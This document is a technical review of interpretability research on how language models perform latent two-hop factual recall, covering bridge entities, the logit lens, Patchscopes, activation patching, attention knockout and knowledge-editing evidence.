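# Unwritten bridge entities in two-hop recall by language models

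## Two-hop questions and how a transformer recalls a single fact

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Given "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", a large model can supply "Lula" because it stored that fact in its weights during training. The prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" has the same correct continuation, but it doesn't name Stevie Wonder. Getting from the song to the answer takes two steps, first from the song to its singer and then from the singer to his mother. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) builds its study around this example and uses notation that fits every query of this kind.

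A two-hop query is a question that can only be answered by chaining two facts. Each fact is a triple of an entity, a relation, and another entity. The two triples, (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3), share the entity e2.

| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | head entity, which appears in the prompt | "Superstition" |
| r1 | relation of the first hop | singer |
| e2 | bridge entity, which does not appear in the prompt | Stevie Wonder |
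| r2 | relation of the second hop | mother |
| e3 | answer entity | Lula |

Finding e2 from e1 is the first hop, and finding e3 from e2 is the second. Some papers start counting at e0, so their e1 is the bridge and their e2 is the answer.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out the bridge before it answers, as in "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder." In latent reasoning, this intermediate step stays inside the network. Yang and colleagues point out that whether a model reasons this way matters in practice when someone edits its facts. When an engineer edits a model's fact about who sang a song, the answer about the singer's mother should also change if the model chains its facts, but it stays the same if training stored that answer as a separate fact.

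### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: each of its units, called heads, gives a weight to every position it can read from and adds a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to produce its output. With $x_i^{\ell}$ for the vector of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some normalising steps,

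$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution from attention and $m$ the contribution from the MLP. Layers add to the vector and never swap it for a new one. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector of the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become the probabilities for the next token.

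Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "mother" contains nothing about the song. The earliest position that can hold everything the first hop needs is the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'", which is usually the last token of the head entity's name (t1 in some papers). The model makes its prediction at the final token of the prompt, "is" (t2 in some papers). Any account of two-hop recall has to explain how information gets from t1 to t2.

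Layers also run in a fixed order, and each has its own weights. Layer 20 cannot use what layer 30 computes, and the model cannot use a name that first appears at layer 30 to retrieve a fact stored only in the weights of layer 10.

### Reading the vectors and changing them

The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer, multiplies it by the model's output matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. If "Stevie" ranks high at the end of the description in layer 20, the first hop has probably happened by then. The method depends on middle layers using roughly the same directions as the last layer, and they often don't. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of open models, and that representations drift from layer to layer even where the method seems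 to work. A low rank is therefore weak evidence that an entity is missing.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself as the decoder. A researcher takes a vector from one run, inserts it at the "X" of another prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and lets the model continue the text. This yields whole phrases. It also works in early layers. Vectors from the last token of "Alexander the Great" decode first as Great Britain, then as the Great Depression, and only later as the king. The paper acknowledges a weakness, which is that the layers after the insertion can add information that the vector never held. A vector that holds only the song could be decoded as "Stevie Wonder" because those later layers did the first hop themselves.

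Activation patching tests whether a vector matters to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the routine: run a source prompt and save its internal vectors, run a slightly different destination prompt with one saved vector pasted over its own, and see how far the output moves. Pasting from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether the vector is enough to restore the answer. Pasting in the other direction tests whether the answer depends on it. (Back-patching is a variant that copies a vector from a later layer to an earlier one at the same position.)

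The result reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Between "the singer of 'Superstition'" and "the singer of 'Thriller'", the song differs as well as the singer, so a successful patch at the end of the description does not by itself show that the bridge caused the change. If the answer needs two components jointly, restoring either one alone changes nothing, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy circuit. An unchanged output therefore does not always mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, although *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, reads it that way. Heimersheim and Nanda add that backup components sometimes take over from a disrupted one and hide part of its effect.

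Attention knockout sets the attention score from one position to another to minus infinity in chosen layers, which makes the attention weight zero and stops information from flowing directly between them. The information can still get through if it moved before those layers or takes an indirect route through other tokens. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found such a route in prompts like "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the attribute passes through the relation tokens before reaching the final token.

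### Recalling one fact about a named entity

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised account of single-fact recall using the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLPs there combine the two into one feature for the man, and that feature triggers stored associations such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Another head then carries the retrieved information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

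Much of the evidence for this picture comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They used about 1,200 queries for each of two models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers), and included only queries that the model answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with the answer "Apple".

Their account starts at the last token of the subject's name, where attributes of the subject accumulate. They used the logit lens to list the top 50 tokens at that position and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, armor, Tony and Stark. Early MLP sublayers supply most of these attributes. Switching off ten consecutive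 early MLP sublayers cut the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention sublayers.

Meanwhile, information about the relation moves to the final token. Blocking attention from the final token to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and that effect peaked in later layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of recall across languages, used nearly the same test and found that both subject and relation reach the final token in layers 10 to 20, for English and non-English prompts alike.

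The last step is to select the attribute the question asks for, and attention in the upper layers does most of this. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, at least one attention sublayer added to the final token a vector whose top-scoring token was the answer the model gave. In the subject's vector, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. So the heads select one attribute from many, and they appear to use the relation, which is already present at the final token, as the query. The study includes only queries the model answered correctly, and its attribute counts rely on the logit lens, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

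Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had already pointed to the same position with a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's embeddings in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and then restored one internal vector at a time. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They hypothesize that MLPs in the middle layers store facts and recall them when processing the subject's last token. The storage part of this hypothesis is less certain because, as Geva and colleagues note, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that editing weights outside the locations such tracing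 identifies can also change a fact.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and LLaMA models matched the MLP account, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more. The evidence for this was mixed, because cutting those attention layers out of the restored run barely reduced the effect, and only a blunter knockout supported the claim. Early attention may also be doing something other than storing facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reported a strong early attention effect in GPT-J and attributed it to the model gathering the pieces of a multi-token name. All of this activity is still at the subject's last token.

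Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, disagree with the view that the lookup happens at the subject's own token. For "The capital of France is", they find attention heads that carry "France" to the final token, where a late MLP turns it into "Paris". In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the country becomes visible at the final token at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. Their tests cover only two relations, capitals and product developers. But the disagreement matters for two-hop queries because a late lookup at the final token could still use a bridge entity that arrives late, whereas an early lookup at the subject's token could not.

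### Why the bridge has no position of its own

Suppose a prompt names both Stevie Wonder and Michael Jackson. The layers collect each man's attributes at the last token of his name, so his birthplace and mother are represented at separate positions, with Michigan and Lula at "Wonder" and Indiana and Katherine at "Jackson". If the question is where Wonder was born, attention can retrieve Michigan from "Wonder" without also retrieving Jackson's attributes.

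A single vector doesn't automatically record which attribute belongs to which entity. The usual working assumption is that a vector is a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that such a sum has no structure, so a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck have the same representation. Likewise, a sum that contains Wonder, Jackson and both their birthplaces doesn't record whose birthplace is whose.

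In a two-hop query about the singer of "Superstition", no token names the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, so information about him has to be stored in a vector that also represents something else. The obvious place is the vector at the last token of "Superstition", which already holds the song's attributes, including its singer. If later layers add the singer's own attributes there, the vector will contain both 1972, the song's release year, and 1950, Wonder's birth year, with nothing to mark which year belongs to which. The other candidate is the final token's vector, but that vector also has to become the prediction.

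A network could get around this by storing two items in separate slots of one vector. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that does this with two fixed matrices, $r = Ax + By$. The song could occupy one slot and its singer the other. But the same feature then has two directions, $Av$ and $Bv$, which they call echo features, and a layer that has learned to respond to one may not respond to the other. They leave open whether trained networks use this scheme.

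### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues documented a gap between the single facts that GPT-3 models could recall and the two-hop questions they could answer. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) recounts this finding and reports the same pattern in newer models. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, among those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly.

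Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 two-hop queries. For 400 of them it answers both single-hop questions correctly, and of those 400 it gets the two-hop version right 240 times and wrong 160 times. The gap is 160 out of 400, or 40%. Dividing by all 1,000 queries would give 16%. The wording in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, "proportion of examples", fits either calculation, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking the denominator.

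Suppose the model also answers 30 of the other 600 questions correctly, even though it missed at least one of the two facts for each. It probably didn't get those answers by chaining the facts. More likely, it used a shortcut that reaches the right answer without the bridge, for instance because "Superstition" and "Lula" appeared together in the training text. Some of the 240 successes may also come from shortcuts, and the gap cannot separate them from the rest.

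Researchers have offered three explanations for the 160 failures. The network may identify the bridge too late, after the layers that could supply its attributes. It may identify the bridge in time but hold it in a form, or at a position, that the later layers cannot use. Or it may never identify the bridge, and instead rely on an association between the words of the prompt and a likely answer.

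## Where in the network the bridge entity can be read out

The three explanations make different predictions about where the bridge entity can be read out. If the network works it out too late, it should appear only in deep layers. If later layers can't use it, it should appear early enough, but the answer should still be wrong. If the network never works it out, a search should not find it in any layer. Two studies from 2024 made the first broad searches for bridge entities in large models trained on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues studied three sizes of LLaMA 2, one of Meta's open model families. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) covers two sizes each of LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia, a family designed for research. All of these models came out in 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

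### A score for recalling the bridge

Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts, each with a matching one-hop prompt, from the public database Wikidata. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer" and "birth city of novel's author". The set is weighted towards well-known entities and leaves out cases where the head and the bridge are the same. It includes some prompts that a model could complete without the bridge, such as "The president of Somalia was born in the country of", where the answer is Somalia.

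For the first hop, they define an internal entity recall score. It takes the vector $x^{\ell}$ at the end of the description, applies the logit lens, and records the log probability of the first token of the bridge's name:

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2) = \log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\,W_U\right)_{e_2^{(0)}}$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's output matrix, LayerNorm is the normalising step before it, and $e_2^{(0)}$ is the first token of the bridge entity's name, which is "Stevie" in the running example.

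No particular value of this score shows that a model has recalled the singer, so the test compares two prompts. One comparison changes "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checks whether the score for "Stevie" rises. But it could rise even if the network ignored the words "the singer of", because the vector at the end of a song's title collects the song's attributes anyway, including the singer. A second comparison therefore keeps the song and changes the relation, for instance from "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'". Some of the replacement relations are awkward, such as "the country which does not have Zagreb as its capital" for countries described by their capitals. A network could easily bring up Croatia in response to that too, and the comparison would then miss a real first hop.

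In the 7-billion-parameter model, the score rose at the best layer for 71% of prompts when the song changed, and for 63% when the relation changed. Chance is 50%, and a rise of any size counts. If prompts with no first hop split evenly between rises and falls, 71% would correspond to a real effect in about 42% of prompts, with the score rising by chance in half of the rest.

The 71% peak comes at layer 31, the last layer when counting from zero. At that depth the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the word after "Superstition", and no later layer could use it for a second hop. The peak for changed relations, at layer 20, is more useful evidence because 11 layers follow it.

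The score also depends only on the first token of the bridge's name, so it can't distinguish the University of Mumbai from the University of Birmingham, both of which are bridges in TwoHopFact. To validate the score, Yang and colleagues placed a comma after the description, where a writer might add the singer's name ("The mother of the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, increasing the score made the model more likely to continue with the bridge's name.

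### Testing the second hop with a small push

A model may have stored the wrong mother for Stevie Wonder. If it chains its facts, it will then give the same wrong name for the two-hop prompt. For this reason Yang and colleagues ignore the true answer and measure how closely the model's predictions for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" agree with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With $p_2$ and $p_1$ for the two probability distributions over the next token, the consistency score is

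$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2), \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

and a higher value means that the predictions are more alike.

The test then moves the vector at the end of the description a tiny distance in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, $\hat{x}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \alpha \nabla \text{EntRec}(x^{\ell})$, and succeeds if $C$ rises by any amount as $\alpha$ increases from zero. By the chain rule, the slope of $C$ at $\alpha = 0$ is the dot product $\nabla C \cdot \nabla \text{EntRec}$, so the test succeeds when the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart. Two random directions meet this condition half the time, and a model with random weights did score about 50%.

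At the best layer, consistency rose for 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model. Yang and colleagues then counted the prompts that passed both tests at the same layer. In the 7B model, this share peaked at 46% with changed head entities, such as songs, and at 38% with changed relations, against 25% by chance. These figures are close to what we would expect if the two results were independent, since 0.71 × 0.64 is 0.45 and 0.63 × 0.64 is 0.40. The comparison is loose because the separate peaks come from different layers, but it gives little sign that prompts that pass the first-hop test are more likely to pass the second.

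Success rates differed widely between types. For "president of anthem's country", the second-hop test succeeded for more than 80% of prompts in all three models, and the first-hop test, with changed anthems, succeeded for 92% to 100%. But that type has only 38 prompts, and the example given by Yang and colleagues names an anthem, "Azat u ankakh Artsakh", whose title contains the country's name. For "founder of person's undergraduate university", which has 1,122 prompts, the second-hop test also succeeded for more than 80% of prompts in all three models. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types had more than 64% of their prompts (0.8 squared) pass both tests when the head entity was changed.

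### Why only the first hop grew with model size

Increasing model size from 7 to 70 billion parameters raised the first-hop figure from 71% to 78% when the head entity was changed and from 63% to 76% when the relation was changed. The second-hop figure stayed flat, and the number of types above 80% on the second-hop test fell from ten to five.

Yang and colleagues don't establish why the second hop stays flat as models grow. They suggest that the cause may be a limit of the transformer architecture or of how these models learn from text, and they connect the result to Press and colleagues' finding that the compositionality gap does not shrink with model size. But results from three sizes of one model family can't separate these causes.

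Part of the difference may come from the tests. The first hop is a single-fact lookup, and larger models have stored more facts. TwoHopFact includes prompts whether or not the model can answer the single-hop questions, so a model that has learned more singers and novelists will pass the first-hop test more often even if its reasoning is no better. The second-hop test changes one vector at one layer, along one direction chosen by the logit lens. If the 70B model spreads the computation over more of its 80 layers, a change at any one of them may have less effect. Yang and colleagues say that tracking a single layer could make their figures a lower bound.

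### Queries that leave out the easy guesses

Biran and colleagues started with 82,020 two-hop queries, also from Wikidata, and tried to remove those that a model could answer by a shortcut. They tested each model on two incomplete versions of each query. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono, they used "The spouse of the performer is", which leaves out the song, to detect models that name a popular person. They used "The spouse of Imagine is", which leaves out the performer relation, to detect a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono. If a model answered either version correctly, they dropped the query for that model. This removed 10% to 14% of the queries, depending on the model.

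The filter can miss an association that a model holds, because a damaged prompt is odd text. A model may complete "The mother of 'Superstition' is" with a proverb as readily as with a name. The filter also can't catch a two-hop fact that a model stored as one unit, because the model needs both the song and the relation to find it.

They built two sets from the remaining queries for each model. The correct set contains queries where the model answers both the two-hop question and the first hop alone. The incorrect set contains queries where it answers each hop alone but not the two-hop question, which is the kind of failure the compositionality gap measures. They sampled up to 100 correct and 50 incorrect queries for each type of bridge entity, which left between 172 and 656 queries in each set. Because of this sampling, the size of a set doesn't indicate how often a model succeeds.

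### Reading the bridge with Patchscopes

The Patchscopes prompt that Biran and colleagues used lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation", and ends in an "x", where the vector is inserted. They inserted the vector from each layer at every layer and generated three continuations each time. They counted a source layer as holding the bridge entity if at least one continuation was about it.

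The bridge entity could be read out at the end of the description in 41% to 78% of cases across all models and both sets. The table gives the results for the correct sets, with the mean layer of the first successful reading in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Queries | Bridge, end of description | Bridge, final token | Answer, final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 388 | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
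| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 554 | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 379 | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 656 | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 173 | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 172 | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |

The first readings at the end of the description come, on average, between a seventh and a third of the way through the network. Yang and colleagues' scores peaked much later, probably because the tools differ. In LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues found two clusters of successful readings, one from early layers and one from late layers. The late-layer readings worked almost only when they inserted the vector after the final layer, which is nearly the same as using the logit lens. So the logit lens finds the bridge late because that is when the bridge starts to look like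 a word the model is about to produce, while Patchscopes can pick it up much earlier.

At the final token, the bridge was readable in 25% to 75% of cases across both sets. It first appeared there in later layers, between a third and a half of the way through the network. The answer was also readable at the final token, in 71% to 86% of correct cases and 33% to 65% of incorrect ones.

In every model, the bridge became readable at the end of the description before the answer became readable at the final token, as a two-step process would require. At the final token itself, however, the answer became readable before the bridge, on average, in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models. These averages are over different groups of queries, so they don't show the order within any one query. They do make it hard to argue that the bridge must reach the final token before the model can look up the answer.

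The bridge can also be read out about as often when the model fails as when it succeeds. It was readable for 49% of correctly answered queries and 48% of incorrectly answered ones in LLaMA 2 13B, for 46% of both in LLaMA 3 8B, and slightly more often for incorrectly answered ones in Pythia 6.9B. Biran and colleagues instead emphasize the layer where the bridge appears, which tends to be later when the model fails.

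### Chance matches in early layers

For a 32-layer model, this procedure produces 3,072 continuations for each position in a query (32 source layers, 32 target layers, three samples), and some of them will name the right entity by chance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, repeated the set-up on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with different questions. They warn that vectors from early layers can produce nearly random text, which often mentions common entities, such as countries and cities, that may happen to match the bridge. A chance match in an early layer distorts the mean first layer most, because it replaces the later, genuine reading.

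They addressed this by discarding the continuations least similar in meaning to the original query. Most filters barely changed the results, but with the strictest ones, which discarded 90% of the continuations, the bridge first became readable at later layers. For two-hop queries that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, filtering across the whole dataset raised the mean first layer from 4.6 to 6.3 at the head entity and from 11.8 to 13.2 at the final token. The bridge still appeared earlier at the head entity than at the final token, as Biran and colleagues had found. The exact layers are less dependable, since Biran and colleagues reported 8.9 and 14.3 for the same model. For questions with more hops, Liu and colleagues report that the answer can become readable before the first bridge does, which they call layer-order inversion.

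It is also somewhat unclear what should count as a match. A continuation such as "Superstition: a 1972 song by Stevie Wonder" mentions the bridge, but the vector that produced it represents the song. Biran and colleagues require a continuation to be "of" the bridge entity and don't spell out how they treat such mentions. However, the prompt that receives the vector doesn't contain the words "the singer of", and Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that using a separate prompt keeps out any further information from the original one. If the vector held only the song, the later layers would have no cue to turn it into the singer.

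### Blocking the path to the final token

If the first hop happens at "Superstition" and the prediction at "is", information has to move between them. Biran and colleagues tested this with attention knockout. They blocked the final token from attending to the end of the description in a window of seven consecutive layers, because information tends to move over several layers. If the model stopped giving the right answer, they took those layers to be carrying critical information. For queries the model already answered incorrectly, they counted any change in the generated text, which is an easier criterion to meet.

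They combined the knockout with two other signs that the bridge had reached the final token. At that token, either the bridge was the top-scoring token under the logit lens for a layer's attention or MLP output, or Patchscopes successfully read out the bridge. At least one of the three signs was present in 78% to 97% of correct queries and 71% to 95% of incorrect ones. In the correct sets, the earliest sign appeared on average between layers 10 and 16 in the five smaller models and at layer 29 in LLaMA 3 70B.

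Biran and colleagues publish only the combined figure, so the effect of the knockout alone is unknown. In the four LLaMA models, Patchscopes found the bridge at the final token in 34% to 46% of correct queries, so the knockout and the logit lens together must account for at least another 41 to 48 percentage points. The test is also weaker for the largest model, because seven layers are only 9% of an 80-layer model but 22% of a 32-layer one.

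A successful knockout shows that the computation at the final token depends on information from the end of the description. That information could be the singer, or it could be the song, with the remaining steps happening at the final token.

### The "Superstition" prompt, stage by stage

Biran and colleagues' account suggests the following for the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", with the mean layers for LLaMA 2 7B as a rough guide.

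In the first hop, the early layers build up the vector at the last token of "Superstition", as they do in single-fact recall, and by about layer 9 Stevie Wonder can be read out from it.

Information from that position appears to reach "is" from around layer 13. By about layer 15, the vector at "is" can itself be read as the bridge entity, here Stevie Wonder, in the 41% of queries where this reading works.

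The relation "mother" also has to reach "is", but Biran and colleagues did not trace how either relation enters the two-hop process. They list this as one of the gaps in their account.

At about layer 16, the answer, Lula, can be read out from the vector at "is". The upper layers then make "Lula" the most likely next word, and the MLPs contribute more to this than attention does.

The last step is the weak part of this sequence. On average, the bridge and the answer first appear at the word "is" less than one layer apart, and in three of the other models they appear in the opposite order.

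### When the reading fails

In the correct sets, Patchscopes failed to find the bridge at the end of the description for between 25% and 54% of queries, even though the model answered them correctly and the researchers had filtered out the obvious shortcuts. Either the network never represented the bridge there, or Patchscopes missed it.

The answer column of the table gives a rough idea of how often Patchscopes misses an entity that is present. When a model outputs "Lula", the vector at the final token must contain that answer by the last layer, because the prediction comes from that vector. Patchscopes found the answer in only 71% to 86% of correct cases, which Biran and colleagues attribute to approximations in decoding. If it missed the bridge at the same rate, the true share of bridges at the end of the description would be about 62% to 77% in the LLaMA models and close to 95% in the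 Pythia models. This correction is rough because the two miss rates may differ, and it still leaves a sizeable minority of correct LLaMA answers with no sign of a bridge at that position.

The miss rate for bridges could well be higher. Ghandeharioun and colleagues found that Patchscopes describes rare entities much less accurately than popular ones. Its descriptions also got worse when they inserted vectors beyond the first few layers, possibly because later words can still attend to the original "x" in the layers before the insertion. The Google research group PAIR, in its online introduction to the method, says that choosing where to insert a vector and how to word the receiving prompt takes human judgment. Biran and colleagues tried every layer but used only one prompt. And if a network stored the bridge in a separate slot of the vector, as in the scheme Wattenberg and Viégas describe,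 a prompt designed for ordinary names might not reveal it.

The other possibility is that no bridge was there. The model may have stored the two-hop fact whole, used an association that the filter missed, or worked out the singer at some other position. Biran and colleagues regard their readings as lower bounds, which is right as far as missed bridges go. But chance matches inflate the figures, and neither study measures how many there are.

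## Whether the bridge's attributes are stored with it or looked up later

Patchscopes can decode the vector at the end of "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" into the name Stevie Wonder, but this doesn't show where the network gets his mother's name. When a prompt names Wonder, early MLP layers add facts about him to the vector at the last token of his name, and attention in the upper layers retrieves the requested fact. The network might do the same when the prompt doesn't name him. Under this hypothesis, early loading, it would identify Wonder at "Superstition" and add his birthplace, instruments and mother to the vector there, and attention would then carry his mother's name, Lula, to the final token. In the alternative, late lookup, attention carries only Wonder's identity to the final token, and MLP layers there supply his mother's name.

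Early loading requires spare layers between the first hop and the transfer to the final token, while late lookup requires the upper layers' weights to store the fact about Wonder's mother. If the network loads Wonder's attributes early, his mother Lula should be readable at "Superstition" before she is readable at "is", and attention should write the answer into the final token's vector. If it looks the fact up late, Wonder should reach the final token first, MLPs should then write the answer, and erasing Wonder from that vector should disrupt the answer.

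### Reading the answer at the head entity

Liu and colleagues took their questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions. For two-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the answer first became readable at layer 5.2 on average at the last token of the head entity, and at layer 10.1 at the final token. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the network represents Lula at "Superstition" about five layers before it does at "is", as early loading predicts.

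The other averages at the same position make this hard to accept. The bridge (the singer) first became readable at layer 4.6, the head entity (the song) at layer 4.7, and the answer (the singer's mother) half a layer later. In GPT-J the answer came first at 3.8, then the bridge at 4.4 and the head entity at 4.8, which is the reverse of the order a chain of lookups requires. A likelier cause is the kind of chance match that Liu and colleagues warn about in shallow layers, since many MQuAKE questions ask for a country, a capital, a language or a continent.

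In Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues' strictest filters moved the answer to layer 7.0 when applied over the whole dataset and to layer 5.8 when applied within each query. The head entity now came first, at layer 4.7, followed by the bridge and then the answer about half a layer later. A chain of lookups would produce that order, but half a layer is a small gap. In GPT-J the gap between bridge and answer stayed under a third of a layer and changed sign between the two filters. The answer is probably present at the head entity's token for some queries, but the averages can't show when it gets there or whether it comes through the bridge.

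Even a clean reading of the answer would not establish early loading, because Liu and colleagues searched only for the entities on the chain. In a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the word "mother" comes before the song, so attention can bring it to "Superstition" and the network could retrieve Lula there directly. Under early loading, the vector also gains facts about Wonder that the answer doesn't require, such as his birth in Michigan. Searching for one of those facts would be a better test.

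Liu and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on generated text. They compared the vector entering each MLP at the head entity's last token with the corresponding vector from each single-hop question. In later layers, the two-hop vector resembled the first-hop vector less and the second-hop vector more. Early loading would produce this shift. But "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'" and "The mother of Stevie Wonder" also share the words "The mother of", which may explain some of the resemblance.

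### Which sublayers write the answer at the final token

Biran and colleagues applied the logit lens to what each attention and MLP sublayer adds to the final token's vector. They recorded the first layer at which the top-scoring token matched the start of the model's output. The table gives the share of queries with a match at any layer and, in brackets, the mean layer for the queries the model answered correctly.

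| Model | MLP, correct | Attention, correct | MLP, incorrect | Attention, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 33.2% (25.2) | 25.5% (24.7) | 28.4% | 14.8% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 68.5% (33.1) | 28.8% (32.0) | 51.5% | 14.2% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 17.6% (27.8) | 9.7% (26.7) | 11.8% | 25.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 48.1% (68.0) | 21.9% (56.3) | 36.1% | 21.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 36.4% (20.5) | 11.5% (21.8) | 33.6% | 28.2% |
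| Pythia 12B | 38.9% (22.4) | 27.9% (22.2) | 47.0% | 43.2% |

Among correctly answered queries, MLPs account for a larger share than attention in every model (18% to 69%, against 10% to 29%). Using much the same criterion, Geva and colleagues found that attention accounted for 68% of single-fact queries in GPT-2. This suggests that two-hop answers depend less on attention retrieving an already stored attribute than single-fact answers do, although Biran and colleagues didn't run single-hop prompts through the same models as a baseline.

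However, the MLP column is not a reliable count of lookups. In LLaMA 2 7B, Patchscopes found the answer at the final token at layer 16 on average, and the MLP updates first favoured it at layer 25. In LLaMA 3 70B the two figures are 31 and 68. By the time an MLP update clearly favours "Lula", the vector has usually encoded that answer for many layers, so the update may only be strengthening an answer selected earlier. The test also misses most queries in some models. In LLaMA 3 8B the two columns for correct answers add up to 27%, so for at least 73% of queries no single update ranked the predicted token first.

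For incorrect queries, the columns count the sublayers that promote the wrong answer. Attention has the largest share of these in LLaMA 3 8B, and its share also more than doubles in the smaller Pythia model. An attention head that fetched the wrong attribute from "Superstition" would produce this pattern. But in both LLaMA 2 models, attention's share falls by about half when the answer is wrong, so the pattern isn't general.

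Liu and colleagues tested the role of attention by running each question with noise added to the head entity, saving the internal activations, and pasting them one at a time into a clean run. Pasting the corrupted output of deep attention layers at the final token lowered the probability of the right answer, and the drop grew with the number of hops. So deep attention layers carry information needed to produce the answer. That information could be the answer itself, already retrieved at the head entity, or it could be the bridge, though few layers would remain to use a bridge that arrives so late.

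### What editing a fact reveals about where it sits

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. It is useful here because researchers choose which weights hold the new fact. If the model still uses the old fact to answer two-hop queries, it must be getting that fact from somewhere else.

Editing researchers call the bridge an "implicit subject" because it is the subject of the second-hop fact but the prompt doesn't name it. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a method called PMET to edit MLP weights in the shallow layers of GPT-J. One of their examples changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model can use Hartford when the edited fact is the first hop, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is". It still answers Madrid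 when the edited fact is the second hop, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Accuracy on the new answer was 64.3% for questions with the edited fact in the first hop and 2.9% for questions with it in the second.

If the network found Spain at the word "Barcelona" and then loaded Spain's attributes with the same weights it uses when the prompt says "Spain", the edit would have carried over. In GPT-J it almost never did, which is strong evidence against the simplest form of early loading. It is weaker evidence about where in the prompt the attributes are loaded, because layers above the edited ones could still load an old copy of the fact at "Barcelona". The edit would also not change a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid that skips Spain.

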